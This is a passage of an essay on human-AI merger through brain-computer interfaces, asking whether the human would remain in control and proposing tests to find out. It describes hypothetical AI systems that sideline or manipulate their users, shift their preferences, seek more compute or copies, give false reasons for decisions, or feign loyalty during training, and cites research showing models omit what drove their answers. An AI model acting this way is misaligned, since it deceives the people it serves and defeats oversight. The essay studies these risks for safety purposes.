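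Finally, the AI must be able to act before the user can object, or to change what the user wants. If its action didn't match the user's intention, an AI with write access to the brain could change either one. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* points out that a device that both reads from and stimulates the brain creates a loop in which the brain and the AI keep altering each other.

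How precisely a device could do this is uncertain. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that no practical obstacles separate stabilising a patient's mood from "nudging". That seems too strong if nudging means producing a particular decision. The man whose stimulator gave him a passion for Johnny Cash shows that stimulation can change a specific preference, but nobody had chosen the singer. Making someone favour one supplier over another would take far more knowledge of that person's brain than anyone has now. Changing their general caution or optimism might be easier, and could change many of their decisions.

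None of these conditions comes from the research on narrating. Narrating could keep the user from noticing and reporting the loss of control, but would not cause it.

### The other hemisphere as an assistant

In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017) thought the interpreter could help. They work on robotic arms for people who have lost a limb, and propose that such an arm have its own goals and learn about its user. One worry is that people may not accept movements they did not directly command.

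They therefore compared the user and the intelligent prosthesis to the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient, with the user as the speaking hemisphere and the prosthesis as the right hemisphere. They suggested that the interpreter might let an amputee experience the prosthetic arm's movements as their own. They expect a device that feels like part of the body to take less mental effort to use.

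One of their examples shows how well such a partnership can work. Experimenters showed a picture to a patient's right hemisphere and asked for a spoken description. The patient began with broad statements. The right hemisphere could hear these and supplied a single word at key moments until the description was right. Patients who did this seemed unaware of the help.

All this is welcome when someone is picking up a cup. But a user who readily accepts the arm may also accept its mistakes, and the comparison is less reassuring when the assistant is a highly capable AI.

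| | Hemispheres after a callosotomy | Person and merged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history | They developed together in one body and stayed connected until the surgery. | A company trains the AI elsewhere. It might then spend years adapting to its user. |
| Shared goals | They depend on the same body and mostly want similar things. | Their goals match only as far as the AI's training and its owner's interests allow. |
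| Relative ability | The speaking hemisphere is usually dominant and more capable. | The AI is more capable, at least in the mergers that Musk and Altman have in mind. |
| Connection | Surgery has narrowed it to deep pathways, cueing and what both sides can see and hear. | Engineers decide how wide it is, what it carries and whether it includes write access. |

Pilarski and colleagues give the user the role of the stronger hemisphere, but the difference in ability could reverse the analogy. A person merged with a superhuman AI would be the weaker partner, closer to the position of the right hemisphere. P.S.'s right hemisphere had a career ambition that he never voiced. A merged human would likewise have preferences that went unspoken, because the AI, as the more fluent partner, would do the narrating.

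Whether the AI shares its user's goals matters more than whether it is stronger, because a stronger partner with the same goals is no threat. The brain's two hemispheres share a body, so an accident that kills one kills the other. An AI could survive its user, and the AI's owner might profit from decisions that the user would regret. Pilarski and colleagues recognise that a prosthesis might have goals of its own, such as keeping its motors from overheating. They propose that it seek its user's approval, so that it learns the user's goals and comes to act in line with them.

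Approval is a weak safeguard if users approve of whatever they can explain. A shopper who praises the jam they rejected gives the experimenter the same feedback they would have given for the jam they chose. An AI learning from such answers would treat its mistakes as good choices, and it could not learn from those mistakes until people noticed them.

A hybrid might do better than P.S. only because its two parts would be connected. P.S. invented a reason because the real one never reached his speaking hemisphere. If the AI gave the user its reasons in a form they could understand, the user would have less need to invent any. But engineers could equally build an AI that sent only its conclusions, or whichever reasons its user found most agreeable.

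Pilarski and colleagues also compare prostheses to guide dogs, which may be the better model. A guide dog must disobey an order that would lead its owner into danger, and trainers regard an overly obedient dog as a failure. The owner chooses the destination but doesn't steer these refusals, and is safer as a result. The owner can also feel the dog stop, so they know who refused and can complain to the trainer if it keeps stopping for no reason. If the two were merged, the owner might experience the refusal as their own wish to wait. The refusal would still protect them on a busy road, but they couldn't tell whether the dog was reliable or just nervous.

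### The best case for merging

Supporters of merging can reply that no human meets the standard of control behind these worries. Unconscious processes already produce much of what people do, from braking in an emergency to finishing a sentence, and people still consider those actions their own. If that counts as being in control, then control doesn't require the verbal self to start or inspect every action, and an AI could become one more process working on the person's behalf.

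Musk thinks a less intelligent part could direct a more intelligent one, because he believes this already happens in every human brain. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he says the cortex is "much smarter than the limbic system" but spends much of its time trying to make the limbic system happy. His main example is the enormous amount of thought people put into finding sex, along with the computing power that dating apps now add. He suggests that people might likewise be a "source of will" for an AI far cleverer than they are.

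*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts on the brain and AI, describes how such an arrangement could work. It divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the brainstem. Humans and squirrels may learn in similar ways, but they learn to do different things because their steering parts reward different results. The steering part doesn't have to understand the plans it rewards. A fairly simple circuit can detect sugar and reinforce whatever led to it, even a clever plan for getting into a bakery.

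A stronger intelligence can serve a weaker one. Another argument for merging is that people outside a powerful AI might have even less influence over it than people merged with it. Musk told Fridman that for an AI communicating at computer speeds, dealing with an unaided human would be "like talking to a tree".

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav calls the comparison with the limbic system "leaky". The limbic system does not have different goals from the cortex and a greater intelligence as an optimiser (a system that searches for whatever best achieves some goal). Living with strong urges has therefore given nobody practice at sharing a brain with a system that can plan better than they can.

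This reply works well against Urban's version, in which the AI joins the limbic system and the cortex as another character in the mind. It works less well against Musk's, in which the person takes the limbic system's place and the AI takes the cortex's. In that version the smarter layer serves the other one, and Musk is right that the cortex often serves the limbic system.

The cortex serves the limbic system because that older part of the brain has supplied the rewards it learns from since before birth. An AI would already have aims from training done by someone else. To put the user in the limbic system's place, engineers would have to make the AI's aims depend on signals from the user's brain, and keep them dependent as the AI became more capable. That is the problem of aligning AI, which means getting it to pursue what people want. An implant might carry the signals, but it would not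 make the AI act on them.

Even the cortex serves the limbic system imperfectly. Musk remarks that most sex has nothing to do with having children. The urge evolved because it led to offspring, but people used their cortex to invent contraception, which lets them satisfy the urge without having children. An AI that learned to please its user's limbic system could find similar shortcuts, such as producing contentment directly, especially if it could stimulate the brain.

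In the "benign scenario" Musk described to Fridman, the AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy". Even if it did this without taking shortcuts, the person's appetites would be in charge. Fridman objected that human will includes more than urges, for example the wish to relieve suffering. Musk replied that not everybody has that wish, though he agreed that some people have higher-level goals. He didn't explain how those goals would take priority when they conflicted with the urges.

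The word "benign" also carries a lot of weight. Inverse reports another appearance on the podcast in which Musk imagined a third layer "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" that would nonetheless coexist with the other two "in a benign manner". People were supposed to merge with AI to make it safe, but here its safety is part of the description of the merger. (Whether the merged person would still be the same person is a further question, which the philosopher Susan Schneider raises in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019).)

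### Why a faster connection may not help

However closely engineers connect an AI to the brain, the human stays in control only if the cortex can direct what the AI does.

niplav argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's plans, question it or inspect its workings. With a BCI they could do the same things more quickly. If the BCI made them twice as effective at supervising an AI, they would lose the advantage as soon as the AI became twice as capable.

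The same reasoning applies to larger improvements. If an AI's speed doubles every *T* years, a connection that makes its supervisor *k* times faster preserves the original balance for:

*time gained* = *T* × log₂ *k*

With a doubling every year, a tenfold improvement would last about 3.3 years and a thousandfold improvement about ten. Ten years is generous, since people probably can't make conscious decisions much faster through any connection. A few years could be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer, but niplav points out that researchers making AI more powerful could buy the same implants.

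Once the AI is better than its user at most of a job, the user also becomes the bottleneck. A reader of *Cyborgism*, a post about working closely with language models, applied Amdahl's law, a rule about how much one can speed up a process by speeding up part of it. If an AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is:

*S* = 1 / (1 − *p*)

An AI that does 90% of a job can make the pair at most ten times as fast as the person alone, because the person still has to do the other 10%. An AI that does the whole job has no such limit, so a company that kept its merged employees in charge of every decision might lose business to one that didn't, even if no AI wanted to get rid of people. Musk's hope that merged people would have no separate AI to fear depends on no separate AI existing, and the speed advantage would give someone a reason to build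 one.

niplav's most alarming objection concerns write access. Human beings have long experience of other people trying to manipulate them through speech, and have evolved some resistance to it. They have had no such experience of hostile signals sent straight to their neurons. Restricting an AI to a few signals in one small area might not be enough, because the parts of the brain are not neatly sealed off from one another. An AI that took control of its user in this way could use them to obtain more computing power or run more copies of itself.

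A read-only connection would prevent that attack, but an AI could still manipulate people through anything it shows them. niplav imagines an AI that alters its own inner workings so that researchers inspecting them see something designed to win their sympathy. More ordinary methods may be enough, since the biased writing assistants moved people's opinions by suggesting how to finish their sentences.

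An AI could also have a reason to remove its user from decisions. If it is trying to achieve a goal as fully as possible, and the user has a different goal and can interfere, it will do better without the interference. It could exclude the user without hurting anyone. For example, an AI trying to get the supplier's contract refused could stop consulting the manager, or consult her only after making the alternatives look bad.

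An AI that made decisions for a manager merged with it would have no reason to stop her from saying "I decided that". A manager who believes she is making the decisions doesn't call an engineer, and her confidence reassures her colleagues. If people readily accept actions that fit their general intentions, the AI could take away her influence while she continued to convince others, more effectively than anyone else could, that she was in control.

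This objection applies to an AI that pursues a goal single-mindedly. niplav, who admits to being neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, assumes such an AI mainly because theorists lack good mathematical descriptions of the alternatives. Many AI systems might never behave that way, but the merger proposals are meant to protect people from the ones that do.

### Can the human be the only one steering?

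*Cyborgism* proposes to avoid the conflict by using AI that has no goals of its own. The post recommends that safety researchers work with language models that have not yet been trained to behave as assistants. Such a model continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently pursue any goal. The researcher would supply all the direction and be "the only one steering". If the AI had preferences, they could be "quietly steering the process in the background".

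The post describes a tool called Loom, which displays possible continuations of a text as the branches of a tree. Janus, who created it, writes little by hand. Janus generates between a few and about a hundred continuations, picks one, and usually chooses again within a paragraph.

Picking one of a hundred equally likely continuations supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. At one bit per character, a 500-character paragraph contains roughly 500 bits, so Janus contributes little more than 1% of the information in it. Yet someone who chooses again every paragraph can steer a text a long way from where it would otherwise have gone, provided that the model offers continuations that vary enough.

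Readers disagreed about whether the human would be in charge. One objected that we don't know how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of. Another listed three outcomes (the person in control, the machine in control, or something in between) and thought only the first was likely to be safe. A third expected failure to look more like a new goal that neither part had at the start than like a struggle for power.

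That last possibility is hard to detect. Suppose a writer slightly prefers dramatic continuations, and the software learns to offer more of whatever the writer picks. The drafts and the writer's taste both become steadily more dramatic, though the writer never intended to write melodrama and the software wasn't designed to produce it. Examining the writer or the software alone would not reveal the cause. One would have to compare the pair's work with what the writer would have produced using different software.

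Another reader was enthusiastic about the approach but thought it false to say without qualification that the human steers. The model also determines where the text goes between human choices. This matters more when the gaps between choices are longer, and the merger proposals would lengthen them. In Bashkansky's coffee episode, the AI starts a task by itself, which is exactly what *Cyborgism* aims to avoid.

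The post also warns that people will be tempted to collect data on the human's choices in order to automate them. The arrangement that keeps the human in charge produces the data needed to replace them, because a record of every branch Janus picked would be good material for training an AI to pick branches as Janus does.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, accepts a more active role for the AI and proposes a different division of work. People would provide the evaluative judgement and AI the large-scale computation, each doing what the other could not. The paper suggests this could preserve "active human control", but it also warns of misattribution, cognitive surrender and dependence on the AI as an oracle.

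The division is appealing, but judging is only as good as the material one judges. It is also hard to confirm that people are doing their share. One measure the paper proposes for how closely a person and an AI are coupled is the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much one can learn about either one's decisions from the other's. This is the same in both directions:

*I*(person; AI) = *I*(AI; person)

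The score measures how closely the person and the AI match, but not which of them leads. It would be just as high if the person had got used to agreeing with the AI as if the AI faithfully followed the person.

### Unnecessary if aligned, unsafe if not?

niplav's arguments suggest a dilemma. If an AI is already aligned, people don't need to merge with it to keep it under control. If it isn't, they would be giving a dangerous machine access to their brains. Either way, merging doesn't solve the problem.

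"Aligned" can mean several things. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew discuss AI that is aligned with human intentions, meaning that it does what people want. They argue that this isn't safe enough, because AI can also change what people want. An AI rewarded for satisfying preferences may learn to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In their simulations, AI could drastically alter people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

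A simple calculation, separate from their simulations, shows how a weak influence could win. Suppose each experience pushes a preference by about *σ* in a random direction, while each contact with the AI pushes it by a much smaller amount *b*, always in the same direction. After *n* experiences and *n* contacts, the random pushes have mostly cancelled out and typically add up to *σ*√*n*. The AI's pushes add up to *nb*. They become equal when:

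*n* = (*σ* / *b*)²

If each of the AI's pushes is a hundredth as strong as a random one, their cumulative effect matches that of the random pushes after 10,000 contacts, or about three months at a hundred a day. Real preferences are probably more stable than this, because friends, habits and convictions keep pulling people back. But a merger would multiply the contacts, and could let the AI influence the thoughts that would otherwise pull its user back.

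An AI that did what its user wanted could therefore still end up determining what the user wanted. One could reply that a properly aligned AI would not do this, but then the first half of the dilemma applies. Merging with such an AI might be pleasant or useful, but people would not need to merge with it for protection.

The second half is convincing for an AI that plans against its user. Many systems would fall in between. They might aim to help but misunderstand people, or serve their users in most things and their owners in a few. The table shows what a connection to the brain would probably add in each case.

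| The AI | What read access would add | What write access would add |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues what its user wants and understands it well | Speed and convenience | New ways to influence the user by accident |
| Tries to do what its user wants but often misunderstands | Better guesses and earlier signs of a mistake | A risk that it changes the user's wishes to fit its mistakes |
| Mostly serves its user but also maximises engagement | Better predictions of what the user will put up with | A direct way to make the user more engaged |
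| Has other goals and plans around its user | Warning of when the user is about to object | A way to stop the user from objecting |

Read access is most useful when the AI lacks knowledge. If it has the wrong aims, the same information helps it get around the user. The dilemma is too sweeping, because a connection could improve a well-meaning but clumsy AI. Write access does little for human control in any of these cases, though it may be useful for other things, such as restoring sight.

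This suggests a more modest role for BCIs, as a source of data about what people value. niplav describes a system in which an AI presents possible outcomes, a person's brain activity indicates how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to bring about the best. Brain data might reveal more than a spoken yes or no, such as a slight distaste that someone doesn't think to mention when approving a plan.

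Researchers would first have to learn which signals correspond to which reactions, partly from what people said about their reactions. They might also find no list of values to read. niplav doubts that the brain clearly separates what a person ultimately wants from the means of getting it. A flash of desire for a cigarette does reveal something about a person who is trying to quit, but an AI that gave it too much weight would buy them cigarettes.

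Better data could also make an AI less inclined to ask. Suppose it believes that its guess about the user's wishes is right with probability *p*, that a wrong action would cost *L*, and that interrupting the user costs *q*. It does better to ask only if:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*

If a mistake costs £1,000 and an interruption £10, the AI should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. At 95% it asks, but if brain data raises its confidence to 99.5%, it goes ahead, at an expected cost of £5. If that confidence is justified, going ahead saves £5 on average compared with asking. If the AI is right only 90% of the time, each action costs £100 on average, and the AI has stopped asking the person who could have corrected it.

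Collecting such data doesn't require a merger. Volunteers could wear a device that only records for a few hours in a laboratory while an AI learned from their reactions. Everyone else might benefit from the better-informed AI without connecting anything to their brains. After the exercise, niplav valued BCI research about one and a half times as highly as before, but was still unconvinced that it is a promising way to make AI safe.

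## How to test who is steering, and designs that keep the human in charge

Someone will have to check whether a person connected to an AI is steering it, and asking the person won't settle the matter. Therapists and families faced a similar problem in the early 1990s with facilitated communication, a technique for people with autism or other disabilities who speak little or not at all. A helper holds the person's hand or arm while they type, and should steady it without guiding it. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), describe the hopes this raised when people who had never spoken seemed to type meaningful sentences and even long reports.

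The helpers believed that the words came from the people whose hands they held. If a helper was wrong, the person had no obvious way to tell anyone, because whatever that person typed went through the helper.

### What the helpers had seen

Staff at a centre in New York State wanted to prove that the technique worked. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 of the centre's most competent typers with nine helpers, showing them pictures of familiar objects and asking them to type the names. On some trials only the typer saw a picture. On others the typer and helper each saw a picture, sometimes the same and sometimes different, and the helper could not see the typer's. When the pictures differed, every correct answer named the picture the helper had seen.

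*Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the technique, adds that nobody in 180 trials clearly identified a picture that only the typer had seen. Some answers were unintelligible, and others were real words unrelated to the typer's picture. The helpers had believed firmly in the technique, and the result devastated them. The typers had agreed to the study through facilitated typing, although the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

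In another 1993 study, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues gave 21 people 20 hours of training, then tested them with helpers who could neither see nor hear the questions. None of the 21 showed any unexpected ability to read or write, though some helpers had reported new abilities during the training.

People can compose a sentence without knowing they did. When Wegner and colleagues told students to answer easy yes-or-no questions at random, the students still got 82% of them right. What people know affects what their fingers do, even when they try not to use it. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, 40 students learned facilitated communication from a training video and used it with an actor posing as a disabled woman. Most attributed all of the typing to her, yet 89% produced answers that matched information the researchers had given them, most of which she did not know.

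Wegner and colleagues also tested whether belief in facilitated communication affects whom people credit for the answers. In this version of the experiment, students answered for a partner who had heard no questions, so the answers came from the students themselves. Beforehand, some watched a film presenting facilitated communication as a breakthrough, and others watched one debunking it. The first group gave their partner 41% of the credit for the answers and the second gave 24%, though both groups did about equally well on the easy questions.

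A merged human would make the opposite mistake and claim the AI's work as their own, but their sincerity would be no better as evidence. Wheeler and colleagues remarked that messages typed with a helper were unlikely to contradict what people assumed about the technique. Asking a hybrid whether its human half is in charge has the same flaw, because the answer comes from the system being tested.

A 2014 systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship*, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". In *Facilitated Communication* (2018), the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association calls the technique discredited and lists false allegations of sexual abuse among its harms.

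Related methods, in which people spell words on a letterboard with a helper's prompting, are nevertheless growing in popularity. Allen (2026), in *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism*, reports that the US health secretary's new autism panel is championing assisted spelling. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for studies of these methods that could show who the author was, and found none. Users and families therefore have no good way to know who writes the messages, though the lack of such studies is not evidence that the helpers do.

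Some researchers are less pessimistic. The Transmitter reports that the psychologist Vikram Jaswal regards a 2020 eye-tracking study as evidence that letterboard users were spelling their own thoughts. It also describes a study of whether users could pass on a message, which was due to appear in a journal in 2018. Publication fell through after a mother who had acted as her son's helper revoked her consent. In *Independent typers exist*, a reply to critics, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) point to people who type without help. These people can clearly write for themselves now, but this doesn't establish who wrote what they typed earlier with a helper. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* makes a claim about style, but a user might affect a text's style without deciding what the text says.

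### A goal the AI cannot guess

The picture test worked because the experimenters gave the typer and the helper different information and checked whose information the answer matched. Researchers could do the same with a hybrid. Before each trial, an experimenter draws one of four cards at random, each naming a restaurant, and shows it privately to the user, who then tries to get the hybrid to book that restaurant. The AI's only clue to the card is the user's signals, since knowing the user's habits doesn't help it predict a random draw.

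Over 100 trials, an AI that ignored the user would book the right restaurant about 25 times. That holds even if it books the same one every time, because the cards are random. A score of 34 or more would come up by luck only about 3% of the time. If the AI follows the user on a share *s* of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is:

*hits* = 100 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / 4)

So 70 hits would suggest that the user steered about 60% of the bookings, give or take 12 percentage points. A score far below 25 would mean that the outcome depended on the user's goal but went against it, as on the swapped trials of the face experiment, when people received the picture they had rejected.

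Unlike in the picture test, a device that reads the brain might pick up the name on the card as the user reads it, before the user has formed any intention. The bookings would then match the card even if the user wasn't steering. One remedy is to give the user a private rule that changes from trial to trial, such as "book the next restaurant on the list after the one on the card". An AI that had picked up only the name would then book the wrong restaurant.

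The private-goal test covers intentions the user could state. Testing for wants the user hasn't put into words is harder, because researchers can't assign them with written instructions. They could instead change the want itself, for example by running the same trials before and after lunch, and see whether the bookings change.

An AI could score well on this test and still steer its user. If it booked the right restaurant 99 times but overrode its user on one large payment, it would score 99 out of 100, so the trials have to include important decisions. The experimenter also supplies the four options, whereas in daily life the AI might decide which restaurants the user hears about. Some cards should name a restaurant that the AI would not have suggested. An AI that could recognize a test might also follow its user only during tests, which is a reason to scatter the trials through normal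 use.

### Mismatches planted on purpose

Another approach is to make the hybrid do the wrong thing and see whether the user notices. With the user's general consent, researchers would occasionally have it do something other than what the user had asked for, such as booking a different restaurant, and undo it afterwards.

Suppose the user catches each planted mismatch a quarter of the time, close to the most generous estimate for the original face trick. The chance of missing ten in a row is:

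0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, or about 6%

A user given ten planted mismatches would therefore nearly always complain about at least one. But the user would still miss seven or eight of them on average, and would miss real mistakes at the same rate.

The calculation also assumes that the user's chance of catching each mismatch is independent of the others, which is doubtful. Someone who catches one will probably watch more closely for the next. Users may also differ in how often they catch mismatches. If a quarter of users caught every mismatch and the rest caught none, the average rate would still be 25%, but 75% of users would miss all ten. Researchers would have to look at individual users as well as the average.

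The experimenters would also need to count objections to actions they hadn't altered. A user who objects to a quarter of the altered actions and a quarter of the unaltered ones isn't detecting the alterations.

The mismatch test measures whether people notice a loss of control, not whether they have control. A bus passenger can notice a wrong turn without being able to prevent it. Someone might also score 95 on the private-goal test and still miss most planted mismatches, because they have little reason to check an AI that nearly always does as it is told. That user is steering but might not notice if the AI stopped following their instructions.

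Planting mismatches can also change what users prefer. In some choice-blindness studies, people who accepted a swap later preferred the option they had originally rejected. Researchers would have to disclose their alterations to users, and even that might not fully restore the old preferences.

### Whether the AI has changed the goal

Both tests take the user's goal as given. If an AI has spent a year shifting its user's tastes toward what it prefers, the user will ask for that and get it, so there will be no mismatch to detect. The user can still score 100 with the cards because the experimenter chooses those goals.

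Researchers can test for this kind of influence by reversing the test: they vary what the AI does and check whether the person's intention follows. Suppose the AI is set to lean towards aisle seats in a random half of 200 bookings. If the user asks for an aisle seat in 70 of those 100 bookings and in 50 of the other 100, the lean accounts for about 20 choices in every 100.

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) suggests a related measure, which is how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Like mutual information, this gap doesn't by itself show whether the person is following the AI or the AI is following the person. Choosing the suggestions at random would help, because a random suggestion cannot be influenced by what the person thinks.

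Slow changes are much harder to detect. In the earlier example, each of the AI's pushes is a hundredth as strong as the ordinary ups and downs in a preference. Even averaged over 100 trials, those ups and downs would be about ten times as large as the push. Only the accumulated effect would be visible, and measuring it would take months. Researchers could randomly assign people to an AI that leans one way, an AI that leans the other way, or no AI, and compare their views at the end. The experiments with biased writing assistants did something similar within a single session.

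A user can't be their own comparison group. They could write down their priorities before getting the device and review them every year, but people also change their minds for good reasons. Switching the device off for a while might help, as it did with the man who loved Johnny Cash only when his stimulator was on. Someone who had acquired a taste by arguing for it would probably keep it with the device off.

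### A language model in place of a brain

No healthy person has an implant that lets a capable AI write to their brain, and implanting one for an experiment would be hard to justify. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project from the MIT Media Lab, uses a large language model as a stand-in for the human. A second system, which the researchers call an AI-Symbiont, reads and alters the model's internal activity.

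To find meaningful directions in that activity, researchers compare it across two contrasting kinds of prompt and treat the difference as a direction, for example towards more careful reasoning. They can then push the model in that direction while it works. In the simulation, pushes that suited the task improved performance, but badly chosen ones reduced it by a larger amount. The researchers infer that the risks of badly aimed brain stimulation may well exceed the benefits of well-aimed stimulation.

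That inference is shaky. Training has already tuned a language model to do well, so a random change is more likely to harm it than to help. This might be less true of a brain with a specific fault that a stimulator corrects. A push could also raise someone's test score while taking a decision away from them, so better performance doesn't establish control. The approach may be more useful for trying out tests of steering. Researchers can reset a model to the same state, which they can't do with a person, then change only its goal or only the push and see which change alters the outcome. They could also ask the model to explain an answer that the push had caused.

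### Intentions on record

Testing is difficult partly because people usually report their intentions when they already know what happened. A hybrid could require its user to state an intention before the AI acted, either in words or with a deliberate signal. Testers could then compare the user's later explanation with that statement. This works only if the user states the intention before the AI suggests anything, since a suggestion can shape it. It is also slow, and it covers only what the user thought to specify. For example, nearly any reply the AI might send would match the intention "Deal with this offer."

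Approving plans covers more, but like any veto it is limited by time and attention, and it gives the user no say over the plans the AI considered and dropped.

Someone outside the hybrid should keep a record of what the user states or approves, store it where the AI can't change it, and read it. A sheet of paper that seemed to show their own answers led the Swedish voters to defend opinions they did not hold, and a user would presumably trust a log at least as much.

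The log would be far more informative if it included the AI's default, which is what the AI would have done each time without any signal from the user. Suppose a user makes 1,000 decisions, and the default matches the user's stated intention in 950 of them. The table compares an AI that usually follows the user with one that ignores the user.

| | Matches when the default agreed with the user (950 decisions) | Matches when it differed (50 decisions) | Overall match |
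|---|---|---|---|
| The AI usually follows the user | 950 | 45 | 99.5% |
| The AI ignores the user | 950 | 0 | 95% |

Both records might look excellent from the overall figures alone. The difference shows only in the 50 disagreements, which nobody can find without knowing the AI's defaults. Because an AI could misreport its defaults, a separate copy of the system with no access to the user's signals would be a better source for them.

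A read-only connection provides a narrower guarantee that is easier to verify. If a device can't stimulate the brain, the AI can't use it to plant an intention directly. But engineers have to consider the whole product, not just the electrodes. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe sleep headbands that read brain activity through the scalp and play sounds to alter it, which gives them a form of write access without an implant.

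### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who warned that a BCI's AI might learn to nudge its user, want such systems to have a fiduciary duty. Doctors and lawyers have this kind of duty to put their clients' interests first, because clients depend on them and can't easily check their work. Their paper includes a draft clause for a privacy law that would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on any business that collects or processes neural data. The business could not use the data against the consumer's best interests, and would have to continuously monitor any AI acting on that person.

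The proposal would also build the duty into the device. One AI model would decode brain signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian" model would check each action and block any that broke the rules. The device could prepare a response using brain activity that comes before a conscious intention, but it could not start an action from that activity alone. A strict version of this rule would have prevented the coffee episode, in which an agent began work on a plot that its user had formed no intention about.

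To catch errors, the system would regularly compare what it had decoded with what the user then consciously did, and recalibrate if the two disagreed. But a user who accepts the device's action as their own will probably keep acting in line with it, so the comparison would miss the error. It would be safer to compare the decoded signals with intentions the user recorded beforehand.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe a problem that could develop even in a well-designed BCI. As its sensors deteriorate, the AI may fill in missing signals to keep the device working, and at some point it will be inventing the user's intentions instead of recovering them. The paper recommends monitoring for this, and for a gradual drift towards whatever interpretation keeps the user engaged. Repeating the private-goal test every few months would be one way to do so, because a decoder that was inventing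 intentions would match the cards less often.

A legal duty would give companies a reason to care who is steering. But courts mostly act when somebody complains, and a user who mistakes the AI's choices for their own sees no reason to complain. So the independent review bodies in the proposal may matter more than the right to sue, if they run tests rather than only asking users whether they are satisfied.

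Loyalty is also different from obedience. A guardian model is steering when it blocks an action for the user's good, like a guide dog that refuses to cross. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users overrule the AI, which would return the decision to them but let them reject good advice. They acknowledge that a guardian could refuse too much, fail in situations its training didn't cover, or learn to look loyal during training while pursuing something else.

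### Regulating the pair

Gutoreva and colleagues doubt that controlling the AI from outside can work. They argue that by the time a person supervises an AI, it may already have shaped what the person notices and which options they consider. They propose "cognitive co-regulation", in which designers treat the person and the AI as one system whose parts keep each other in check. They suggest, among other rules, that the AI should justify its claims, signal its uncertainty and draw on a variety of sources.

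They have a point about supervision, since the manager can't object that a supplier is missing if she has never heard of it. Their rules might help her, particularly the one about variety. But a human-AI pair can be stable and productive with the AI leading, so regulating the pair well doesn't ensure that the human stays in charge. Gutoreva and colleagues say that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that how to measure its central ideas remains an open problem.

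### The AI's own account

Both proposals rely partly on the AI explaining itself. Gutoreva and colleagues want justifications, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' draft clause would require companies to make substantial AI decisions explainable to users and regulators. But an AI's explanation of its actions can be wrong, just as a person's can.

Researchers have tested AI models much as Gazzaniga tested P.S., by planting the cause of an answer and then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Both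 models are well out of date and the figures may be different for current ones, but the results show that a fluent, relevant chain of reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

An inaccurate explanation from the AI would be especially hard to catch in a hybrid, because the user might pass it on as their own. Suppose the manager's AI refuses the supplier's offer because the AI's maker earns a commission from a rival supplier, but it tells her that the delivery dates were too loose. She checks the dates, finds them loose, and gives her colleague that reason. Although she has checked more than most people would, she is still wrong about why the company refused.
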